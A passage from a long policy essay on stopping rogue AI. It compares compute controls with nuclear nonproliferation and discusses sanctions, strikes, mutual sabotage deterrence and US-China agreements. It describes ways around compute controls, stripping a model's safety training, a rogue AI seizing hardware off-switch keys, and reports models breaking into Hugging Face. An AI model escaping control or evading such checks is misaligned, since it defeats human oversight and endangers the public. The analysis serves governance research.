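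The disclosure does not make thresholds useless. Replying to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir_Nesov noted that it covers only "most" Claude models, and guessed that the strongest, Fable and Mythos, used more than 10^26 operations. If Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 and this year's better methods cut that to a third, a copycat would still need 10^26. These are outsiders' guesses, but they address the compute that dangerous abilities require, which matters more than the compute an average release requires.

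### Getting around the controls

A developer could split one training run among many sites, each too small to attract attention. Sastry and colleagues note that this is getting easier as new training methods require less communication between chips. Splitting a run avoids the need for a conspicuous building, but it doesn't hide the chip purchases. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, custody records and whistleblowers should work even against a run spread over small clusters.

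Those records would not cover chips that were already in private hands when the registry began. Shavit counted hundreds of thousands of them in 2023. Many lacked the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to find some of them. These chips will matter less as newer ones outperform them. Until then, inspectors can't guarantee they will detect a training run small enough for a patient cheat to complete on a stockpile of old chips.

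Some dangerous models need little compute. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips could perform 10^23 operations in about ten weeks. For this reason, a 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold for models trained on biological data at 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than for other models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, since some large models may be harmless and some small ones may be harmful.

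Models also gain abilities after the training run that a threshold measures. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single GPU. An operator can also let an agent work longer on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that raising an agent's computing limit changes which tasks it can solve, and warns that evaluations with modest limits understate what models can do. A model that passed its tests under a low limit could be more dangerous when someone runs it with a higher one, and the training threshold would not detect the difference.

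Copied weights are the hardest case for compute control. Shavit admits that once somebody has trained a forbidden model, others can copy it without detection and run it on consumer GPUs. Stopping that at the hardware level would require policing individual citizens' computers, which Shavit considers highly unacceptable. Compute control can make it harder to create a dangerous model and harder for a rogue AI to rent thousands of chips at once. It does very little against one copy running on one machine, so it depends on companies keeping their weights secure.

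### Buying time, and what to spend it on

Supporters of compute control can accept all these leaks and reply that it only has to delay the spread of dangerous abilities. How much delay it buys depends on three quantities. Let F be the operations a dangerous ability takes today, U the largest run that inspectors would probably miss, and g the yearly gain in efficiency. A hidden project can reach the ability after

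t = ln(F / U) / ln(g)

years. Suppose that inspectors miss runs up to 10^24 operations. If the dangerous ability takes 10^27, the delay is about 3.9 years with sixfold yearly gains and 6.3 years with threefold gains. If it takes only 10^26, the delay shrinks to 2.6 and 4.2 years. Overestimating the requirement by a factor of ten therefore costs between 1.3 and 2.1 years. Another reply to backslashN makes the same point about Plan A, a proposed international slowdown in which developers would share their algorithms openly while inspectors monitored every large cluster. If training a frontier model takes less compute than Plan A assumed, covert projects are easier and the pause can't last as long.

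The formula assumes that a hidden team can use the leaders' methods immediately and benefit from them fully. Leading companies keep many methods secret, which lengthens the delay. Small training runs may also gain less from new methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes algorithms whose advantage grows with the size of the run, and gives a hypothetical example of one that saves about 10 percent at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If much recent progress depends on such algorithms, a team with a few dozen chips is further behind than the formula suggests, though nobody outside the companies has the data to say how much.

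A delay is useful only if people use it to build safeguards that will still work after small clusters catch up. Sastry and colleagues recommend using the compute that governments can control to protect society against the compute they can't. Companies with large legal clusters would run their strongest models to find weaknesses in common software and get them fixed before a hidden project could exploit them. Governments and developers would also have to secure existing weights, fit new chips with the features that verification needs, and learn to tell whether a model will stay under control. Under Pachocki's proposal, a laboratory could cross the next limit only after reaching a milestone in monitoring. If companies use the delay only to build stronger models, defenders will be no better prepared, and the models that thieves could steal will be more dangerous.

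### Could the chips become tools of repression?

Sastry and 18 colleagues call compute governance a "double-edged sword" that could infringe on civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes, and they disagreed about which of their own proposals would be desirable. The danger depends mostly on whether a chip only records how it is used or also restricts it. In Shavit's scheme, the chip stores evidence that an inspector may read months later, but it can't stop any computation. A chip that runs only code with an approved signature lets whoever holds the signing key decide what it runs. The holder could ban reckless training runs, but could equally ban a translation service that exiles use, or all AI work in a country that has quarreled with the holder.

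Controls on computing power carry risks besides abuse by governments. A remote off switch gives hackers something to attack, and a rogue AI that obtained the key could shut down the machines of the people trying to contain it. A registry of every large cluster and its users would also attract spies.

Several design choices limit the damage that controls on compute could do. The hardware guarantees proposal splits the key among rivals so that no government can act alone. Buterin's hardware pause would apply to all industrial-scale chips at once, so nobody could use it against a particular opponent. Logs can store hashes instead of the data itself. Sastry and colleagues would exclude consumer chips and small clusters. They would also reserve controls on compute for harms that society has to prevent because punishing the culprit afterwards would be too late. Ordinary law is enough for less severe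 harms.

They would also have governments periodically review the list of controlled hardware and remove what no longer belongs on it. This conflicts with the purpose of the controls, because better algorithms push regulators to add hardware that ordinary businesses own. Regulators can protect those businesses by keeping the list short, but then the controls will stop working after a few years. Anyone who proposes compute control as a gentle alternative to surveillance should say in advance which the regulator will do.

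## What nuclear nonproliferation shows

Since 1970, an international regime has tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons by tracking uranium and plutonium, without monitoring most people's daily lives. If this approach worked, a defense against rogue AI might not need Bostrom's Panopticon either. That depends on why it worked and how much AI resembles nuclear weapons.

### Accounting for uranium

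Even someone with a perfect design can't build a nuclear bomb without fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the fissile kind, while weapons usually use uranium that contains about 90 percent. Raising the share, which is called enrichment, takes hundreds or thousands of very fast centrifuges. Plutonium has to be made in a reactor, and a chemical plant then has to separate it from intensely radioactive spent fuel.

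The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) depends on this difficulty. It recognizes as nuclear powers the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to pursue disarmament.

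The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the promise through a safeguards agreement with each state. Iran, for example, has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). It must give the agency accounts of its nuclear material, design information for each site, and access so that inspectors can check both. Like warehouse auditors, the inspectors start from the last count, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they measure. Cameras and seals cover the time between visits.

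The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as enough for one bomb. Accounting alone can miss that much. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, its books could be off by 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, even if no one had stolen anything. Chips are easier to audit because an inspector can count them one at a time.

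Exporters and allies also help limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In response, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of reactors, centrifuge parts and related equipment. The United States has also promised to defend countries such as Germany, Japan and South Korea, which gives them less reason to want bombs of their own.

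None of this requires watching the general public. The IAEA's regular budget for safeguards is less than €200 million a year, while Bostrom's freedom tags would cost more than $1 trillion a year even at his hypothetical price. The IAEA's budget somewhat understates the cost of nuclear monitoring, because national spy agencies do much of the detecting and pay for it separately. Those agencies do watch people, such as centrifuge engineers and dealers in special metals, but they choose them because of their work.

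### The record since Kennedy's warning

By March 1963, four countries had tested nuclear weapons. US President John F. Kennedy feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. In *The President's News Conference* (1963), he added that a president in the 1970s might face "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with the bomb.

Today there are nine nuclear states. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists the five recognized powers plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kennedy's numbers, often cited as a failed forecast, described what might happen if negotiations for a ban on nuclear tests failed, and a partial ban followed that August. Nobody knows how many nuclear states there would have been without the treaties, so the gap between 25 and nine doesn't measure the treaties' effect.

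South Africa is the only country that built its own nuclear weapons and then gave them all up. It made six, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the NPT in 1991. Its president disclosed the program in 1993, and inspectors went through years of production records to check that no material was missing.

Iraq showed how much inspectors could miss. It had belonged to the treaty from the start and passed its inspections throughout the 1980s while secretly running a large enrichment program. The inspectors looked only at sites that Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they found that Iraq had used calutrons, among other methods. These were electromagnetic machines that the United States had used during the Second World War, and few people had thought to look for them because most experts considered them obsolete. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement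 that gives inspectors broader access to information and locations, but only in states that accept it.

Inspectors caught North Korea cheating in 1992, when their samples did not match the plutonium it had declared. North Korea threatened to leave the treaty, accepted a freeze in 1994, expelled the inspectors in 2002 and announced its withdrawal in January 2003. It carried out its first nuclear test in 2006, fourteen years after the inspectors' finding. SIPRI estimates that it now has about 60 warheads and enough fissile material for at least 30 more.

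Export controls have also failed to stop some transfers. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor and used them for Pakistan's bomb. He later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through a network of private firms in several countries. Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in 2003, and Libya gave up its program soon afterwards. It had bought centrifuges and a bomb design but had not produced any enriched uranium.

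### What inspectors can see in Iran

Iran is the hardest current test of the nonproliferation regime. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organized nuclear weapons program until 2003 (PBS, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*). A 2015 agreement limited Iran's enrichment and added extra monitoring, but the United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and had the extra monitoring equipment removed in June 2022. The IAEA (2025) concluded that it could never restore its lost knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran had made.

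On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on June 13, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States struck three nuclear sites on June 22. By the end of the month, the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

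The agency estimated that when the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. Inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms of it. At 60 percent, the stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, a little over ten times the agency's 25-kilogram yardstick for one potential weapon, hence the often-quoted figure of ten weapons. Iran would have to enrich the uranium further, but by the standard formula for enrichment work, about 99 percent of the effort is already done. The agency and Western powers believe that most of the stock survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

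An agreement signed in Cairo in September 2025 set out how inspections would resume, but Iran ended it that November. On February 28, 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency once more stopped its verification work. Satellite images from March showed damage to the entrance buildings of the enrichment plant at Natanz and severe damage to a plant that makes heavy water. Inspectors returned in June, but only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

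*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, a Reuters story published in the Jerusalem Post on November 19, reports that Bushehr was also the only site IAEA inspectors visited in the last quarter. For the bombed sites, the agency relies largely on commercial satellite images. Early in 2026 these showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium, but they could not show what the vehicles carried. As of November, the agency did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

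Enforcement has also been slow. The agency's statute requires a formal step after a finding of non-compliance. In September 2026, 15 months after such a finding against Iran, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed a resolution to complete that step, as they explained in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

Iran told the other member states that nothing guarantees the United States won't use inspection data to plan more attacks. An attacker can use a list of nuclear sites to choose targets, though the argument is also convenient for a government with something to hide. A government threatened by rivals over its AI projects would have the same reason not to register its data centers.

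### Uranium, chips and copied weights

The comparison with AI comes out differently for training a leading model and for running a copy of one.

| | Nuclear weapon | Large training run | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Fissile material | Thousands of advanced chips | One rented server, or less |
| What outsiders can detect | Reactors easily, centrifuge plants with difficulty | A very large data center | Almost nothing |
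| Civilian value | Electricity and medicine, mostly with low-enriched uranium | Very high, with the same chips | Very high, with the same file |
| Cost of another copy | More fissile material | Not applicable until training ends | Close to zero |
| Private actors | None known to have built one | About a dozen developers, mostly companies | A huge number |
| Visible test | An explosion | None | None |

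Large training runs are probably easier to find than secret enrichment plants because they use far more power. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb a year takes about 5,000 units of enrichment work, and centrifuges use roughly 50 to 100 kilowatt-hours per unit. That averages 30 to 60 kilowatts, about what a few dozen American homes use. The data center that trained GPT-4 drew at least a few hundred times as much. But this difference disappears as clusters shrink. Sixteen H100s, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, would draw only about 20 kilowatts.

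Civilian and dangerous uses are harder to separate with AI than with uranium. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 5 percent or less, so inspectors can accept that level and treat 90 percent as a warning sign. The distinction is imperfect because enriching to 5 percent already takes about three-quarters of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. But AI has no comparable threshold, because a model good enough to find the security holes in a hospital's software is good enough to break in through them.

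The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that model weights can be copied. Bostrom writes that spies in the American bomb project helped the Soviet Union, but that it would have built its own bomb within another year or two without them. The Soviets still had to make plutonium after stealing a design, just as Libya still had to enrich uranium after its purchases. Someone who steals model weights gets the finished product. The closest nuclear equivalent would be stealing Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, but that would run out after about ten bombs, while weights can be copied indefinitely.

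The number of private actors matters because the NPT binds governments, which then police their own territory. That has been enough for nuclear weapons, which only governments have mastered. According to Bostrom, no group outside a government is believed ever to have had one. A treaty on large training runs could work similarly, since the dozen developers are known companies that answer to a few governments, but it could not reach everyone who has downloaded a model.

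A nuclear explosion is also hard to hide, because instruments around the world pick up the shock waves or radioactive debris. This shaped the 1963 test ban. Kennedy said the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over whether there should be seven inspections or three. They never agreed on a number, so the treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, and left underground tests legal. AI has no equivalent of the explosion. If a laboratory discovers a dangerous ability during private testing, outsiders may learn of it only from an announcement or an accident. Detecting nuclear tests has limits too, because a state can build bombs without testing them, and South Africa had six bombs with no confirmed test.

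The nuclear analogy therefore works reasonably well for someone training a powerful model from scratch. Chips become obsolete within years, while uranium-235 stays usable for hundreds of millions of years, so a gap in the chip records does less lasting harm. The analogy fails for stolen or published weights, and it mostly fails for modifying an open-weight model, because that takes little computing power. It is also of little use for a leading developer that loses control of its own model, since nuclear safeguards are designed to catch states that deliberately divert material.

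### Why so few states built the bomb

Several explanations compete for the credit, and each has a different lesson for AI.

If inspections were the main reason nuclear weapons did not spread further, verification deserves most of the effort. North Korea's case partly supports that explanation, since inspectors noticed the problem early. Iraq is evidence against it, and so is Sweden, which worked toward a bomb in the 1950s and gave up the idea in the 1960s, before the NPT existed.

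Alliances are a more plausible explanation for nuclear restraint in some countries. The United States pressed South Korea in the 1970s and Taiwan in the 1980s to stop secret weapons work, and both depended on American protection. Recent evidence includes SIPRI's report that the United States' relationships with its allies are fraying and that Germany and other European states now want to share in French and British nuclear arrangements. For AI, this suggests offering countries that hold back something in return, perhaps access to the best models and help against AI-driven attacks.

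Deterrence may explain why no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but it doesn't explain why so few states have one, because it gives a threatened state a reason to build its own. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that in November Iranian lawmakers were discussing leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Deterrence also works by threatening something the other side values, such as its cities, and a rogue AI has no cities.

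The least encouraging explanation for why so few countries have nuclear weapons is that most never wanted them. They are expensive, provoke neighbors and earn nothing. If this is the main reason, the nuclear record provides very little evidence about restraining a technology that almost every government and large company wants.

Bostrom partly credits treaties and other efforts against proliferation, but he also thinks humanity was lucky that bombs turned out to be hard to make. That seems right, and the scarcity of fissile material probably made the other factors effective. Because only a few dozen states could seriously attempt a bomb, the United States could press them one at a time, and inspectors could concentrate on a limited number of sites. A scarcity of chips could help control large training runs in the same way while it lasts. But that scarcity would be harder to maintain, because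 demand for chips is far greater than demand for uranium ever was. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips a given model needs, whereas the uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen at a comparable rate.

### A treaty for the few

The NPT restrained most countries by allowing five to keep their weapons. SIPRI estimates that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, and that the United States and Russia held about 83 percent of the usable ones. SIPRI's director calls the exchange of restraint for disarmament the treaty's "grand bargain" and thinks that modernizing nuclear forces is undermining its legitimacy.

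The treaty's review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document for the third time in a row. The immediate cause was a dispute between the United States and Iran. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran, while Iran wanted the text to condemn the attacks on its facilities. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognized nuclear powers for resisting serious discussion of disarmament.

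An AI treaty could easily create the same grievance. Scher and colleagues' draft gives the United States and China each a veto, and the countries whose companies already lead would start with the best models. Other countries might accept that for a while, as most accepted the NPT, but they would have a lasting reason to leave.

A similar privilege for AI would also be more dangerous than the nuclear one. A state can keep a warhead in a bunker for decades, but it has to run a frontier model to benefit from it, and it could lose control of the model by running it. IAEA inspectors have no right to count the material in the five nuclear powers' warheads. An AI treaty with the same exemption would leave out the laboratories most likely to build a rogue AI first.

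## Enforcing a ban on states that refuse it

A holdout state is one that refuses to join a prevention regime or secretly breaks its rules. Bostrom considers even one holdout unacceptable when a single malicious use of a technology could kill billions. He suggests that a global institution could compel every state to do its part, or that one superpower could become dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. No such institution or superpower exists today, so the states that want a ban would have to enforce it themselves.

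A short ban could leave out most countries. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. But they want a halt that could last decades, and a ban that long has to deal with countries that refuse to join.

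A state can refuse a ban in two ways. It can back its own dangerous project, with buildings, chips and a budget that other states can find and threaten. Or it can decline to police people on its territory who run dangerous models on a few rented servers. Sanctions and strikes suit the first case much better, because in the second the state has no project to give up and there is no single building to hit.

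### Pressure on a small holdout

The mildest step is to offer states incentives to comply, and Scher and colleagues suggest security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Most small countries couldn't train a leading model anyway, so they would give up little by accepting. But a state that is rewarded for restraint can threaten to end it. North Korea agreed to a nuclear freeze in 1994 in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors, and the deal collapsed eight years later.

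Refusing to sell AI chips should work better than most embargoes, because so few companies make them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would deny non-members both the chips and the equipment for making them. But an embargo doesn't remove the chips a country already has. A country with 100,000 H100s, each running at 10^15 operations per second, would finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

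General economic sanctions take years to work, if they work at all. The UN lifted most of its nuclear sanctions on Iran after Iran accepted limits in 2015, but the sanctions that followed North Korea's 2006 test did not stop its program. Sanctions may discourage a government from starting an AI project, but they work too slowly to stop a training run that lasts weeks.

Sabotage is faster. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. Attackers could corrupt an AI training run or make the chips overheat, but they would probably have to do it more than once.

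Air strikes do more damage, and an ordinary data center is much easier to destroy than a centrifuge hall under a mountain. But a strike doesn't destroy any copies of the weights stored elsewhere, so it is most useful before training ends. Strikes can also drive a program into hiding. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to secret enrichment work that inspectors missed for the rest of the decade.

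Only occupation could make up for a state's refusal to police its own people, because the occupiers would do the policing. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist, is a discouraging precedent. Even with well over 100,000 soldiers there, the United States and its allies could not stop insurgents from making bombs in private houses, and finding everyone who had a copy of a file would be harder.

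Small countries can also be hard to threaten. North Korea has nuclear weapons, so attacking a data center there could be nearly as dangerous as attacking one in a great power.

### A treaty that authorizes strikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the best-known argument for using force in a 2023 essay for Time magazine. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, even in a country outside the agreement. He argued that they should fear a war between nations less than a violation of the ban, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that reduces the risk of large training runs.

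This follows from his belief that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, since even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. For someone less certain, the case for a strike depends on how much it would reduce the danger. The reduction could be very small if the project would have failed anyway, or if somebody else would have built the same system a year later.

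The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, similarly allows military force, but with more steps before it. Article XII lets members take "Protective Actions" when they have credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty. Except in emergencies, they should first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They may then sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military action.

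The attackers must publicly identify the target and explain what would end the attack. They may not use the attack as a pretext for taking territory or changing the regime, and they must stop once the threat is gone. The other members promise not to retaliate. A state that wants to leave the treaty must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters in that time. It can still be attacked after it leaves.

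The clause covers more than superintelligence projects. The draft treats any unauthorized training run above its caps as aimed at superintelligence, so a state that trained an oversized weather model without permission could become a target. A single member may also attack based on its own reading of the evidence, and the Executive Council reviews the attack only afterwards. The United States and China would each have a veto on that council, so the review would pose little risk to either.

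The draft sets short deadlines to give the council a chance to rule before anyone attacks. An accused member has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. If the council agrees on an inspection, the member must open the site within 24 hours. The IAEA's Additional Protocol already provides for access on 24 hours' notice. Settling a complaint within days would still be much faster than the response to Iran's non-compliance, which has taken more than a year. But the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites.

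The legal basis for enforcing the ban on non-members is weak. A treaty normally can't bind a state that never joined it, yet Article XII applies to non-members too. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs." Training a model is not an armed attack, and few governments would accept such a broad reading if the target were their own data center. Non-members and their allies also would not have promised not to retaliate. The evidence against a state could also be wrong, as it was before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

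Scher and colleagues answer that states already take such actions with or without a treaty, and that stating the conditions openly strengthens deterrence and helps prevent misuse. This is a reasonable defense of having rules, but it doesn't solve the problem that the two states most able to attack would also be the judges.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Most of these steps are much less effective against a great power. The United States and China can each veto any Security Council resolution, and each can retaliate against sanctions by hurting the other's economy. Each also has nuclear weapons that can reach the other's cities. The United States hesitated to attack even before China had such weapons. In the early 1960s, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program but did not, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

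*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers can restrain each other even if they refuse a ban. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first. If a state tries to gain dominance with superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. The rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage is less likely to try.

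The threats form a ladder:

1. Spies watch the project, for example by breaking into its employees' phones and workplace messages.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training run, or steal the weights.
3. Hackers openly attack the data center, its cooling or the power plants that supply it.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data center or its power supply.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

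Hendrycks and colleagues say that this is already the strategic situation and needs no treaty. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. For terrorists and small "pariah" states, which may not respond to threats, they propose chip controls and secure weights instead. They expect the standoff to give way to a slow, jointly supervised development of superintelligence with a very low tolerance for risk, rather than last for decades.

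### What the threat has to achieve

Deterrence works if rivals can see the project, agree with its owner on which activities are forbidden, have the means to stop it, and can convince the owner that they would. Let V be what a state expects to gain from a successful bid for dominance, L what it would lose if rivals stopped the bid, and s the probability that they would. A state that cares only about its own expected gain will hold back if

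s > V / (V + L)

If the gain and the loss are equally large, s must exceed 50 percent. If each of the four conditions independently has an 80 percent chance of holding, s is 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 41 percent, so the loss would have to be about 1.4 times the gain to deter the state. If the state thinks dominance is worth ten times what it could lose, s must be above 91 percent, and each condition needs a nearly 98 percent chance of holding. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why the higher steps of the ladder matter. Threatening cities or armies raises L, but it also makes the threat harder to believe.

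A state that worries about losing control of AI expects to gain less from winning, so it is easier to deter. Persuading governments that rogue AI is a real risk would therefore make deterrent threats more effective.

Detecting a banned project may be the easiest condition to meet when the project needs an enormous new data center. But according to Kaplan's December disclosure, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and 11,600 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in about 100 days. A cluster of that size could sit inside a data center that also serves ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that rivals use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. AI systems could inspect a site and report only whether it was breaking the rules, so that no human inspector would learn its secrets.

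The boundary between allowed and forbidden work is harder to agree on. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without people. In their example, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work 100 times as fast as a person. Even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year. They distinguish this from research in which AI assists people, but the two could look identical from outside, and a laboratory could move gradually from one to the other. They want rivals to spell out the escalation ladder in advance, but this would clarify how states would respond more than what they would respond to.

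*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which studies this kind of standoff under the name "Threat of Sabotage," adds the condition that AI projects must be secure enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the models, but open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this combination because they think security against the most capable states is impractical. This level of security is hard to get right, and it is dangerous for a defense against rogue AI, because a state that steals a model's weights to keep up with a rival creates another place from which the model could escape.

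The ability to sabotage may not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is generally favorable to deterrence, warns that better surveillance could make covert sabotage increasingly difficult. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree not to fortify their data centers, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. That treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew. Hendrycks and colleagues also estimate that building data centers underground would take three to five times as long as usual.

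Covert sabotage is also hard to use as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide an attack, which helps a saboteur avoid retaliation. But a state that blames a software bug will just start again. To deter it, the saboteur has to reveal the attack and risk retaliation. A hidden attack on the training data could also leave a model that behaves in ways its developers don't expect, which is the problem the attack was supposed to prevent.

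*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also asks whether leaders would carry out the threat, and whether slow-moving governments would develop the means to do so in time. A president who dismisses superintelligence as marketing won't risk a war over it, while one who fully believes in it might attack too early, on thin evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues propose putting large data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, but this would also make an attack easier to order.

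MAIM would mainly slow deliberate races, which could indirectly reduce the risk of rogue AI. It would do little about accidents in projects that nobody had forbidden. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were not part of an obvious bid for world dominance, and no rival would have had a reason to bomb them beforehand.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Enforcing a ban in any form depends on the United States and China, whose leaders met three times in 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the new channels for dialogue as promising but uncertain. At the White House on September 24, Xi urged that AI remain under human control while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

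*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements that the two governments published from their September meeting. Both announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for AI incidents. These passages commit the governments to talk, but they do not limit what either country may build, and they set up no inspections or penalties. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

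The November 19 meeting in Shenzhen produced broader promises but less in writing. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it specifically. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026), and neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

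MAIM needs rivals to agree on what is forbidden, so the missing definition is a problem. The wording adds to the problem, since the American text calls all AI "super intelligence" while the Chinese text says "AI." The agreement on military decisions would keep people involved in the use of weapons, but it would not stop either country from training a system it can't control.

The incident channel is the most useful result for a defense against rogue AI. If an escaped American model copied itself to servers in China, American officials could use it to warn China, share technical details and explain that the escape was not an attack. The channel could also keep a failed training run from looking like sabotage. Scher and colleagues recommend such hotlines as an early step toward their treaty, but the two governments are still far from the inspections and limits that would come later.

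### Does mutual deterrence count as centralized control?

Under MAIM, no single body decides who may build powerful AI, and the great powers do not act together. Any rival that considers a project too dangerous can try to stop it, and no one can guarantee that a project is safe from attack. MAIM therefore does not centralize control among the great powers. It also avoids the danger that one ideology could permanently capture a world government.

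Smaller countries would face something much closer to centralized control. Hendrycks and colleagues want the great powers to cooperate in keeping chips and dangerous weights away from terrorists and pariah states, so a few states acting together would decide who counts as a pariah. Having no world authority would not mean less surveillance either, because several intelligence agencies would be spying on the same AI researchers.

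A treaty can also do without a central enforcer. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which states use features built into AI chips to prove to each other that they are following common rules. The chips would not block anything, but a state that broke the rules would face retaliation by other means, and the others would probably stop complying too. This is less violent than MAIM, but the punishment makes the world more dangerous for everyone, so states might hesitate to use it for small violations.

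Both arrangements could still concentrate power inside each country. Private companies build most of the leading models, but a rival would hold their government responsible and might attack its power plants. That government would have a strong reason to monitor every large laboratory and stop any project that might provoke an attack.

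## One actor stopping all others by force

A pivotal act is a single action that stops anyone else from building a world-destroying AI. The first developer to control a very powerful AI would carry it out without waiting for any government, whereas the threats in a standoff between great powers come from rival states. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that humanity needs a pivotal act to survive.

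The term "pivotal act" is deliberately narrow because, as *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* explains, people whose project turns out to matter less than they hoped are tempted to argue that it is still relevant somehow. For example, a machine that could tell whether any mathematical statement follows from the standard axioms would advance mathematics, which might help AI safety. But it would be one contribution among many, and it would not stop anyone from building dangerous AI.

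### The GPU example

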